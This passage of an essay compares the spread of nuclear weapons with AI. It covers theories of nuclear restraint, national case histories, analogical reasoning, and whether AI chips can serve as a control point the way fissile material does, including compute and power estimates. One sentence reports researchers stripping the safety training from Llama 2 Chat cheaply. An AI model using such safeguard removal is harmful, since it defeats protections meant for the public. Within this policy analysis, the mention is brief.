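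The need for tacit knowledge explains why weak industrial states took so long to build nuclear weapons, and why some failed, but it can't explain why Canada, Sweden, West Germany and Japan never built them, since all four had plenty of skilled engineers.

### Explanations of restraint

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan set out three models of why governments seek or reject the bomb. In the security model, governments build bombs because they feel threatened. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers or politicians promote the bomb for their own purposes. In the norms model, leaders want or reject the bomb because of what it symbolizes about their country. Sagan thought different models fitted different countries, so a policy that discouraged one government might have no effect on another.

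A simple inequality shows how the explanations of restraint fit together. Suppose a bomb would be worth B to a government, its programme would succeed with probability s and cost C, and outsiders would discover and punish it with probability p, inflicting a loss L. A calculating government goes ahead only if

s × B > C + p × L.

If B is 100, s is 0.8, C is 30, p is 0.5 and L is 40, the left side is 80 and the right side is 50, so the government builds. If an ally's promise of protection halves B, the left side falls to 40 and the government abstains. But if a government values the bomb at 300, the left side is 240, and the government builds even if L quadruples and raises the right side to 110.

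*Supply controls* reduce s and raise C. After India's test, exporting states agreed on lists of items they would sell only under inspection and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Weapons programmes then became slower and less successful. According to Jacques Hymans's *Botching the Bomb* (2012), all seven dedicated weapons projects that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about seventeen years.

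R. Scott Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubted that supply controls could keep working. He argued from the history of centrifuge programmes that small teams with fairly ordinary equipment could develop simple machines with little foreign help. Centrifuge plants are also easier to hide than the old enrichment plants because they are smaller and use much less power. Kemp concluded that preventing proliferation depends mainly on what governments want. However, building such machines is evidently still hard for some countries, since Iran obtained centrifuge designs in 1987 and did not enrich uranium on any scale until 2006.

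Hymans attributes much of this slowness to management failure. He argues that in many of the later programmes, rulers interfered with their scientists, demanded quick results and rewarded loyalty over competence. Iraq's programme employed thousands of people and spent heavily in the 1980s, but it had produced very little enriched uranium when the 1991 Gulf War began. Supply controls probably made matters worse by forcing Iraq to buy parts secretly. It is impossible to tell from Hymans's figures how much each cause contributed, because the controls tightened in the same years that more countries with weak institutions began trying to build weapons.

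*Security guarantees* lower B. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004), analysed most of the world's countries from 1945 to 2000 and found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they had dangerous rivals and no great-power protector, and less likely if their economies were open to trade. In 1960, American intelligence had predicted that European allies would forgo nuclear weapons as long as they trusted American protection. Britain and France had such protection and built bombs anyway. France's president, Charles de Gaulle, openly doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Paris.

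*Sanctions and force* raise L. Sanctions have a poor record against governments with advanced programmes, but that may be because the threat of sanctions stopped others earlier. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Nicholas Miller, 2014) argues that this threat gives governments that depend on American trade and aid good reason never to start a programme. Force has had mixed results. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret programme, and *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that the attack made Saddam Hussein more determined.

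*Domestic politics* affects both how much a government values the bomb and what it fears losing by building it. Etel Solingen argued in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that leaders who rely on exports and foreign investment tend to avoid nuclear programmes, which endanger both. This fits Singh and Way's finding about trade. Hymans instead emphasised leaders' ideas about their nation in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006). He thought the bomb appealed mainly to leaders who combined fear of an enemy with great pride in their country, and that few did. Lavoy later accepted that ideas explain much about leaders' motives. But he thought most such theories, including those based on a national strategic culture, were like theories based on external threats in not explaining why some countries race for the bomb while others take their time.

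Cost explains less of the overall record than it seems to. McNamara expected many more nuclear states after 1973 because he thought the cost of a weapon might fall by a factor of two to five. Centrifuges made enrichment cheaper, and many more countries became rich enough to afford a programme, yet proliferation slowed. However, the aircraft and missiles needed to deliver the bombs remained expensive.

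The *norm against acquisition* is the hardest to measure. Sagan contrasted France, whose leaders in 1960 saw the bomb as a mark of a great power, with Ukraine in the 1990s, where keeping nuclear weapons would have associated a new state with countries like North Korea. Robichaud thinks the norm may matter more than guarantees, controls or threats, because most members of the NPT see little use for a bomb. He notes that all 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a regional treaty that bans nuclear weapons. But governments that already didn't want a bomb would find such a treaty easy to sign.

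Statistical studies have tried to deal with this problem. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007) that NPT members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation worldwide. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu adjusted for countries' prior inclination to join the treaty and still found that membership reduced the chance of seeking a bomb. All these studies rest on about ten states that built weapons. Alexander Montgomery and Sagan warned in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009) that researchers also disagree about when many of the programmes began, so the results can change with the dates chosen.

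### Sweden, South Korea and Pakistan

Sweden decided against building nuclear weapons, probably mainly because of domestic opposition and cost, although many Swedes also expected NATO to help if the Soviet Union attacked. Sweden had uranium, good engineers and a large aircraft industry. It was outside NATO and close to the Soviet Union, and in the 1950s its military leaders wanted about a hundred small nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. The government planned reactors that could run on Swedish uranium and produce plutonium as well as power. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's federation campaigned against the bomb. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, postponed the decision and allowed only research described as defensive. By the mid-1960s, many officers thought a bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces. The United States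 also offered cheap enriched fuel on condition that Sweden used it peacefully, which made reactors using Swedish uranium less attractive. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and closed the programme over the next few years.

South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn about 20,000 troops. President Park Chung-hee feared that the rest would follow and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. After India's nuclear test, American officials looked more closely at such purchases and recognised what the plant was for. They warned Park that he was endangering the alliance and American financing for his power reactors, and they pressed France to drop the sale. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the plant in early 1976. The United States also forced Taiwan to stop its programme twice, the second time in 1988, after a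 senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been a CIA informant left for the United States. Both governments had a great deal to lose because they depended on the United States for their defence.

Pakistan lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in a war with India in 1971. Its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who had once said that Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary to get a bomb, started a weapons programme in 1972, and India's test two years later made it more urgent. American pressure at first helped block supplies, and France cancelled the agreed sale of a reprocessing plant. Pakistan turned to Khan's centrifuges instead, and China later supplied a weapon design. The United States cut off aid in 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States restored the aid in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan resistance. Pakistan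 could probably assemble a weapon by the late 1980s and tested several in 1998. The United States had put other aims ahead of nonproliferation, as a 1966 US intelligence estimate had warned the superpowers might.

### Treaties, pressure and cost

The September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval carried in Russian argues that people who want to copy the nuclear regime give its institutions too much credit. According to the essay, superpower pressure or the cost of a programme often restrained states more than treaties and inspectors did.

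The essay names ten states that abandoned or lost their nuclear programmes or weapons, and it doesn't treat the Non-Proliferation Treaty as the main cause in any of these cases. It attributes five mainly to outsiders: American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, Israeli air strikes on Iraq and Syria, and American and British pressure on Libya. It gives internal reasons for the other five. The cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, Argentina and Brazil turned to regional cooperation as they became democracies, and South Africa disarmed as apartheid was ending.

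Some of these explanations are too simple. Argentina and Brazil signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, when both still had military governments, so democracy can't be the full explanation. Cost was only one of several reasons in Sweden. Treaties and pressure also worked together. When American officials pressed South Korea, the NPT gave Park a definite commitment to make, and inspections then gave the United States some chance of learning whether he kept it. The essay also considers only countries that had a programme, so its list would omit a treaty that reassured two neighbours enough that neither began one.

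The NPT was weak at first. Besides France and China, six states with active weapons programmes stayed outside it in its early years, and Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. It became more useful as exporters tightened their controls and more countries joined. The essay is therefore probably right that the treaty alone would have restrained few determined governments, and right that India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea got their weapons despite it. But security guarantees, aid, threats and air strikes were also policy choices, so crediting them does not support the view that policy has no effect.

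### Whether the regime is weakening

Experts disagree about the state of the nonproliferation regime. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) calls it robust and credits it with holding the number of nuclear states to nine. The description of a Lawfare podcast, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, July 2026), referred to its "breakdown".

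In the most serious recent case, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and international inspectors could not verify afterwards what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Other governments may conclude that they are likely to be attacked if they come close to a bomb, but they may also notice that nobody has bombed North Korea since it built one. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia and other countries, and Russia later invaded it. Polls have found for several years that around 70 per cent of South Koreans want their country to have its own bomb, partly because they doubt that American protection will last.

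The existing nuclear states are also adding to their forces. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says that the United States, China and Russia all want to upgrade their arsenals, including with smaller weapons for regional wars. The regime has never controlled this vertical proliferation well. Robichaud notes that the two superpowers still had 57,000 weapons between them when the Cold War ended.

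Allison and Herzog worry that AI will make secret programmes harder to detect. In their model, AI steadily improves the technologies that help states build weapons, while detection improves only in occasional steps, so outsiders become less certain of what a state is doing. The result is more a warning than a forecast, since it depends on growth rates that they vary from one simulation to the next.

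No country has joined the nuclear states since North Korea's first test in 2006, and the *Foreign Affairs* essay still counted nine in September 2026. Recent events have weakened the nonproliferation regime by giving several governments stronger reasons to want a bomb. But the forecasters of the 1960s wrongly assumed that a country with both a reason to build one and the ability would soon do so.

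### Which claim the nuclear record refutes

The nuclear record refutes both Healey's claim that every state able to build a powerful weapon will build it and the strong version of the diffusion claim, in which a technology reaches most capable countries soon after its invention. More than eighty years after Hiroshima, more countries have some nuclear latency than have a bomb.

The principles, the designs and much of the equipment for nuclear weapons spread, often with official help. Governments showed restraint later, when they decided what to do with what they knew or could get. The shortfall from the forecasts therefore doesn't support the idea that governments can keep the knowledge secret.

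The policy claim is also wrong if it means that no policy can slow any country down. American pressure stopped active programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. We don't know how much policy reduced the total number of nuclear states, because we don't know how many of the 21 states that explored the bomb without building it would have stopped anyway. Some, like Sweden, had good reasons of their own for stopping.

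This history is consistent with the invention claim, that the world could not have gone without nuclear weapons indefinitely once physicists had discovered fission. It is also consistent with a narrower diffusion claim, that such weapons spread to great powers and states that feel gravely threatened. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all had the bomb within twenty years of the United States. West Germany and Japan had the industry to do the same, but they had lost the war and relied on American protection. Allan Dafoe describes a mechanism in which competition eliminates societies that refuse a decisive technology, but this did not happen to West Germany or Japan, and both became rich.

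## What the nuclear comparison has to show to support a conclusion

A single counterexample, the bomb, is enough to refute the claim that every powerful technology soon reaches everyone able to build it. Predicting whether AI will spread is harder. The argument that governments kept the bomb from most countries, and can therefore do the same with AI, is an analogy, and its strength depends on why the bomb spread so little.

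### How an argument from analogy works

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha sets out the basic form of such an argument. Applied to AI, it runs:

1. Nuclear weapons and AI are alike in certain known ways.
2. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons.
3. Therefore governments can probably limit the spread of AI.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion false. Another similarity does not always make the conclusion more likely, and Bartha repeats an example of one that gives no support. Among swans, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

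In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out what an argument from analogy needs. She compared the two cases in a table, with similarities between them running across and connections within each case, such as cause and effect, running down. Her causal condition requires that the shared features help to cause the outcome in the known case, and that there is no compelling reason to deny that they could do so in the new one. She also required that the new case not lack anything essential to how the known one worked.

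In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Bartha considers the causal condition a little too strict. He asks only for a clear connection in the known case, causal or not, some reason to think it could hold in the new case, and no critical difference between the two. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and guessed correctly, without knowing the cause, that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. But Franklin also proposed an experiment to check his guess, and governments can't test a theory about the spread of AI as easily.

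For nuclear weapons and AI, this comes down to two questions. What caused the nuclear outcome? Is that cause also present in AI?

### A bad inference and a better one

The fact that AI and nuclear weapons are both dangerous doesn't show that governments can contain AI as they contained the bomb. Danger gave governments a reason to stop the bomb from spreading, but it also made the bomb attractive. India's test, for example, made Pakistan want one more urgently. Nor does danger give governments the means to stop a weapon from spreading. Kalashnikov rifles have killed far more people than nuclear weapons have, and there are tens of millions of them. The argument from shared danger therefore fails at the first question, however dangerous AI turns out to be.

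A better argument is that both technologies need a scarce input, so restricting the input slows their spread. In Hesse's layout it looks like this:

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Input that builders need | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Suppliers | Few | Few |
| Effect of restricting the input | Slower weapons programmes | Slower spread (inferred) |

There is some evidence that export controls slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Weapons programmes took much longer and failed more often after exporters tightened their controls, although bad management in the later programmes explains part of this. Exporters can also restrict AI development, at least for now, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that few companies can make.

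Supply controls delayed Pakistan's nuclear weapons program but did not stop it, so the nuclear record supports the conclusion that such controls slow proliferation, not that they prevent it. The comparison also supports a conclusion only about training AI models. Unlike plutonium, published weights can be copied by anyone, so the scarce input gives governments much less control once a developer has released a model.

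The nuclear mechanism carries over to chips only if both answers are yes, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose someone is 70 per cent sure that supply controls slowed the bomb, and 60 per cent sure that chips would work the same way if they did. That person can be 42 per cent sure that the mechanism carries over. In the remaining 58 per cent of cases, the comparison provides no evidence, and they keep the estimate they would have made without it. If that estimate was a 30 per cent chance that chip limits slow the spread of AI, the comparison raises it to 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.3, or about 59 per cent. If they are only 20 per cent sure about chips, the comparison raises it to about 40 per cent.

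Nuclear restraint also had several causes, including alliances, domestic politics and the threat of sanctions, and it is unclear how they combined. If any one of them was enough to keep a country from building the bomb, one might also be enough to limit the spread of AI. If they worked only together, the fact that both technologies depend on a scarce input is weak evidence that AI's spread can be limited. About ten states have ever built the bomb, which is too few to settle this statistically.

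### The general-purpose objection

Many critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) develops this objection, arguing that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that governments can't reliably withhold any of its inputs, and that its strategic value comes in degrees.

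AI's wide range of uses increases demand for it. Most countries that could have built the bomb decided they didn't want it enough. Sweden gave up a weapon with one purpose, and many of its officers preferred aircraft. But a country that gave up advanced AI would lose a tool for medicine, software, administration and war. In the earlier inequality, where a government builds if s × B > C + p × L, this range of uses makes B larger for nearly every government. The causes of nuclear restraint that kept B low are therefore mostly missing for AI, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes AI will spread as little as the bomb did.

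A technology's many uses are less of an obstacle to restricting particular abilities than to restricting the whole technology, because hardly anyone would miss some of those uses. Few of GPT-6 Astra's customers, for example, have a legitimate need for the advanced cyber help it refuses to give.

The essay overstates the contrast in inputs when it describes nuclear technology as dependent on finite raw materials found in few places. Many countries have uranium, but enriched uranium is scarce because few countries have enrichment plants, much as advanced chips are scarce because few companies can make them. The essay accepts that chip production is concentrated, but it cites smuggling and expects Chinese firms to catch up eventually. It treats export controls as a way to gain time, which is roughly what the chip controls have done so far.

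The third difference is that even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner, while an old AI model does not. A government that delays a rival's bomb by ten years still faces a bomb at the end, whereas one that keeps a rival's AI six months behind has some advantage for as long as the gap lasts. The risk of misuse, though, depends on whether a model is good enough for a particular attack. The essay also says that superintelligence could have all-or-nothing value, though it calls the concept unproven.

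It recommends instead that AI be governed by bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for things that many people already have. That may be sensible for most AI, but it is less useful for a capability so dangerous that nobody wants it widely available.

The *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval Politika published in Russian adds that AI has had no Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. This difference is real, but Hiroshima alone did not produce the nonproliferation regime. The NPT opened for signature twenty-three years later, and by then at least four more countries had tested the bomb.

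### What electricity, biotechnology and encryption predict

If the bomb is a poor model for AI, another technology might be a better one. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and others often compare it with electricity. The predictions differ a great deal:

| If AI resembles | It will spread | Governments can control |
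|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Slowly, to a few states | Inputs that are hard to make |
| Electricity | Almost everywhere, over decades | How safely people use it |
| Biotechnology | Widely, except for certain uses | Those uses, while scientists mostly agree |
| Encryption | To anyone who wants it badly enough | Commercial products, for a time |

Electricity spread slowly although hardly anyone tried to stop it. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first commercial power stations opened. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, once owners had redesigned their factories around small motors. If AI spreads the same way, restricting it is both hopeless and unnecessary in the short run. But the comparison is little guide to misuse, because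 criminals can use AI without first reorganizing a business around it.

In biotechnology, scientists restrained themselves. Vermeer counts the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research as a success, and notes that even a Soviet delegation joined the consensus at Asilomar. Scientists agreed less by 2018, when the birth of gene-edited babies in China became public. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. Some scientists then called for a global moratorium, which others opposed. AI researchers disagree at least as much about risk, and their employers have much more money at stake.

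Encryption is the discouraging precedent. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely a government matter. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The US National Security Agency tried and failed to get their research funding stopped. For about two decades, the government classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In 1995 MIT Press avoided the export restrictions by printing the source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, as a book, which people could legally take abroad and scan. After a critical report from the National Academies in 1996 and several court cases, the government largely abandoned the controls.

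Vermeer concludes that the controls probably limited the worldwide use of strong encryption, but that motivated users, presumably including those the agency feared most, got it anyway. American companies lost sales to foreign competitors. Many products kept deliberately weak encryption for export, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick websites into using it.

This failure happened because encryption is software that runs on any computer, and because banks and shops badly needed it. An open-weight model is similar to encryption once it is public, though the largest ones need expensive servers. A frontier model that nobody has trained yet is different, because publishing its source code in a book would not give readers the chips to train it. Vermeer likewise thinks the right precedent depends on the kind of AI. He reserves the nuclear model for systems that could do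 broad harm, take large resources to acquire and use, and depend on physical assets that governments can monitor. For accessible but very dangerous AI, he suggests looking to genetic engineering, and he is wary of copying the encryption rules at all.

### Uses that need less similarity

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argues that critics of the comparison miss much of its value. She reviewed 43 works, found by searching academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language publications, and by following up their references. She kept works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear field. She left out works that didn't engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or proposed extending existing law to particular AI applications.

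Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas:

- the early development of a technology, where Toby Ord argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers shouldn't rely on secrecy to give them time for safety research later;
- international security, where Stafford and colleagues model a technology race in which spending on safety can raise the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner;
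- international institutions and agreements, where many works discuss an AI version of the IAEA and most stress its limitations;
- domestic safety regulation, where Wasil and colleagues want developers to demonstrate, as nuclear operators do, that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance.

She found that these works draw on nuclear history for policies to copy, concepts, warnings about what fails, and precedents that make bold proposals respectable. In her view, none of these uses requires AI to resemble the bomb closely. Her selection rules somewhat favour her finding, since people who think the comparison worthless seldom write detailed studies of a nuclear treaty.

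Part of the criticism doesn't apply to concepts. Game theory, for example, applies to any two players whose payoffs fit the game, whatever they are building. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, suggests that the AI race may resemble Chicken more than the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. The difference matters because a player who is certain that the rival will keep going should swerve in Chicken but keep going in the prisoner's dilemma. Nuclear history can't show which game AI companies are in.

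Warnings drawn from nuclear history need the same test as any other inference. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it, and Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of the works Hatz reviewed, conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. This warning applies to AI only if a rival would see a similar proposal the same way, which is plausible. Hatz also counts it as a useful lesson when researchers find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI because the technologies differ. But critics of the comparison already make that point, so it hardly answers them.

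The objection is weakest against using history to widen the range of options, because doing so requires claiming very little. Bartha distinguishes between showing that an idea is probably true and showing that it deserves investigation. Officials once seriously considered giving up control of atomic energy to an international body. This is a reason to investigate an equally ambitious plan for AI, but it is not evidence that the plan would succeed.

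Precedents can still mislead people about how things are likely to end. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) complains that people facing an uncertain future reach for stories with reassuring endings, such as a nuclear arms race that the great powers managed. This criticism fits some advocates of an AI treaty better than it fits Ratcliffe, who was not trying to reassure people when he spoke of digital nuclear weapons. But it identifies a weakness in the comparison, since the nuclear story isn't over and the absence of nuclear war so far may owe much to luck.

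### The Manhattan Project framing

People who call for a new Manhattan Project for AI use nuclear history to argue for speed. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy, and wants the US government to have time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. She begins her discussion of the Manhattan Project with Albert Einstein, who late in life called signing the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt his biggest regret. The letter, written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany could be building them.

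Germany never made a comparable effort. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three or four years. The Americans could not have known this at the time, but they learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and they continued their own project. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project when he heard the news about Germany.

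The Manhattan Project succeeded because a wartime government paid for everything, directed large companies and had one well-defined goal. Poneman (2024) points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that in AI the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are private. An American government that wants AI quickly therefore doesn't need to start an effort, because one is already under way. People also disagree about the project's lesson. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (The National Interest, 2025) identifies it as talent and steady research funding. Talent mattered, but steady funding is an odd lesson to take from a three-year emergency programme that spent most of its money on factories.

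Gibbons also compares who controls each technology. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. The heads of AI companies decide whether to release a model and answer mainly to investors. Nuclear states keep their weapons in military custody, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. If military custody has kept warheads out of the wrong hands, AI as companies now sell it lacks that protection. Gibbons concludes that the public needs regulation that applies to every developer.

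It is harder to say whether the United States is in a race like the one its leaders imagined in 1942. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* suggests that the usual account is wrong about what China wants from AI. One important difference from the German case is that Chinese developers really are only months behind. Their government's aims are uncertain, but Xi's enthusiasm for open-source models would be strange if it wanted a decisive weapon to itself. An American crash programme could change those aims, however. Stalin made the Soviet bomb a top priority only after the Americans had used theirs.

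## Whether AI chips can be controlled as uranium and plutonium are

The better argument from the nuclear record depends on a scarce input to each technology, fissile material for bombs and advanced chips for frontier models. Each is a *control point*, an input that the technology needs and few suppliers provide, so a government can restrict the technology by restricting the input. A good control point is also detectable, countable and hard to replace, and restricting it interferes little with harmless uses.

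*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for using chips as a control point. It rates the inputs to AI on how easily governments can detect, withhold and measure them, and on how few suppliers there are. Computing power scores high on all four criteria, while data, algorithms and talent score high on none. These ratings are judgements, based mainly on the fact that two people cannot use the same chip's capacity at the same time, while any number of people can use the same algorithm.

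### How fissile material and chips compare

| A good control point is | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | For every nuclear weapon | For training frontier models, much less for running them |
| Scarce | Few countries enrich uranium or reprocess fuel | One company makes most of the advanced ones |
| Detectable | Radioactive, and made in special plants | Only in large numbers |
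| Countable | By weight | By number and speed |
| Hard to replace | Yes | Partly: more of the older chips, or better algorithms |
| Separable from harmless uses | Mostly, by level of enrichment | Only by scale |

AI chips are easier to control than fissile material in one respect, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Each type of dual-use equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to a count cited by Sastry and colleagues. The advantage is shrinking as Chinese companies make more of their own AI chips.

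Restricting AI chips also leaves most computing unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips were under 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. AI chips go out of date within several years, so a country that loses its supply falls behind. Plutonium-239, by contrast, has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a country that has made enough for a bomb can keep it.

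Fissile material is easier to identify than AI chips. Inspectors can measure its radiation and screen for it at ports, while a crate of chips gives off nothing that distinguishes it from other electronics.

### Eight kilograms and 32,000 chips

The IAEA plans its inspections around a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would fit in a half-litre bottle. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the plants that make and handle the material, and keep accounts of what goes in and out.

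Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns that people often mistake the significant quantity for the minimum a bomb requires. The IAEA's figure for plutonium is 8 kilograms, and the US Department of Energy's is 4. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument for cutting the IAEA's amounts by a factor of about eight, which would mean 1 kilogram of plutonium. Moore notes that halving the amount would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency is short of money, so the official figure reflects budgets as well as physics.

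AI has no agreed significant quantity, but 10²⁶ FLOP has served as a rough one. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above that size, though Trump later revoked the order. Suppose a developer wants to complete such a run in 90 days. Each of its chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The number of chips is then:

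- time available: 90 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds
- work per chip: 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.11 × 10²¹ FLOP
- chips needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (3.11 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000

An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 32,000 chips draw about 41 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. That is as much as tens of thousands of American homes use. A site of this size needs a large building, a grid connection and permits, and it is usually visible in satellite images.

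Detection is still not certain. A patient developer could do the same run in a year with 8,000 chips and a quarter of the power. The middle estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024 is 140,000, more than four times the number in the original example. Sastry and colleagues add that owners can hide data centres underground or inside other industrial sites, and that satellite pictures don't show what the computers inside are doing. A government needs reports from the owner to learn that.

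Running a finished model is much harder to detect than training it. One copy of a large model may need a few dozen chips. Three servers with 24 chips in total draw about 31 kilowatts, which many office buildings could supply. A government that can find every large training run may therefore be unable to find the people who run the finished models.

### The same capability on fewer chips

A state that wants a bomb in 2050 will still need kilograms of fissile material. If the lump is too small, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they split a nucleus, and the chain reaction dies out. Skilled designers can use less material by compressing it. The mass required falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density reduces it to a quarter, but explosives can compress metal only so far.

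Nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI. If the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a mid-range estimate, the run that took 32,000 chips would take about 900 after two years and 25 after four. No inspectorate could keep track of every group of 25 chips. Even if the computing needed falls only threefold a year, the run would take about 400 chips after four years.

The contrast between AI chips and nuclear material is a little less sharp than it looks, because physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb but doesn't fix how hard that material is to make. Centrifuges made enrichment easier to hide, which weakened nuclear controls over decades. Controls on AI chips may weaken as much in a few years.

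The best reply is that frontier models use more and more computing. Sastry and colleagues report that the computing used for notable models doubled about every six months from 2010. If that continued for two years, the largest training runs would grow from 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP and would take more than 500,000 of the chips in the example. Training runs for new frontier models would become easier to detect, although older capabilities would become harder to contain. Governments could then control who gets a new capability first, but could only delay its spread to everyone else. Sastry and colleagues largely accept this, and want society to use the delay to prepare.

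A regulator could also lower the threshold every year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues that governments should be able to halt large training runs worldwide, suggests that experts revise the threshold whenever a model matches earlier test results with less computing. The European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. But to keep up with a sixfold yearly fall in the computing needed, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to drop below 10²³ within four years. That is less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The rule would by then cover universities and small companies, and it would no longer exempt most computing.

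Some specialised models need little computing from the start. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models might help somebody design a biological weapon.

### Weights that anyone can copy

Sastry and colleagues liken an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The trained weights then correspond to enriched uranium, except that they can be copied. Stealing 25 kilograms of uranium deprives the owner of it, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, and can then make any number of further copies. Transferring a 200-gigabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes.

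Publishing weights is also worse for control than publishing a bomb design, because a bomb builder with the design still has to find the fissile material, while anyone who downloads the weights can do without the 32,000 chips. Changing the model afterwards is cheap too. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU.

One answer is to guard weights as governments guard weapons-grade uranium. Besides restricting access, a company can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit a second, copying the same 200 gigabytes takes more than 18 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. Keeping out the most capable intelligence services would be much harder, and security can't stop the spread of weights that a developer chooses to publish.

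Governments can also control large-scale use of a model, because the amount of work it can do depends on how many chips it runs on. Someone with 24 chips might run one copy of a large model, while a company with 32,000 could run more than a thousand. Governments can require cloud companies to identify customers who rent thousands of chips and to cut them off if they break the rules. These requirements would limit a rival state that had stolen a model and wanted to run many copies of it as researchers or hackers.

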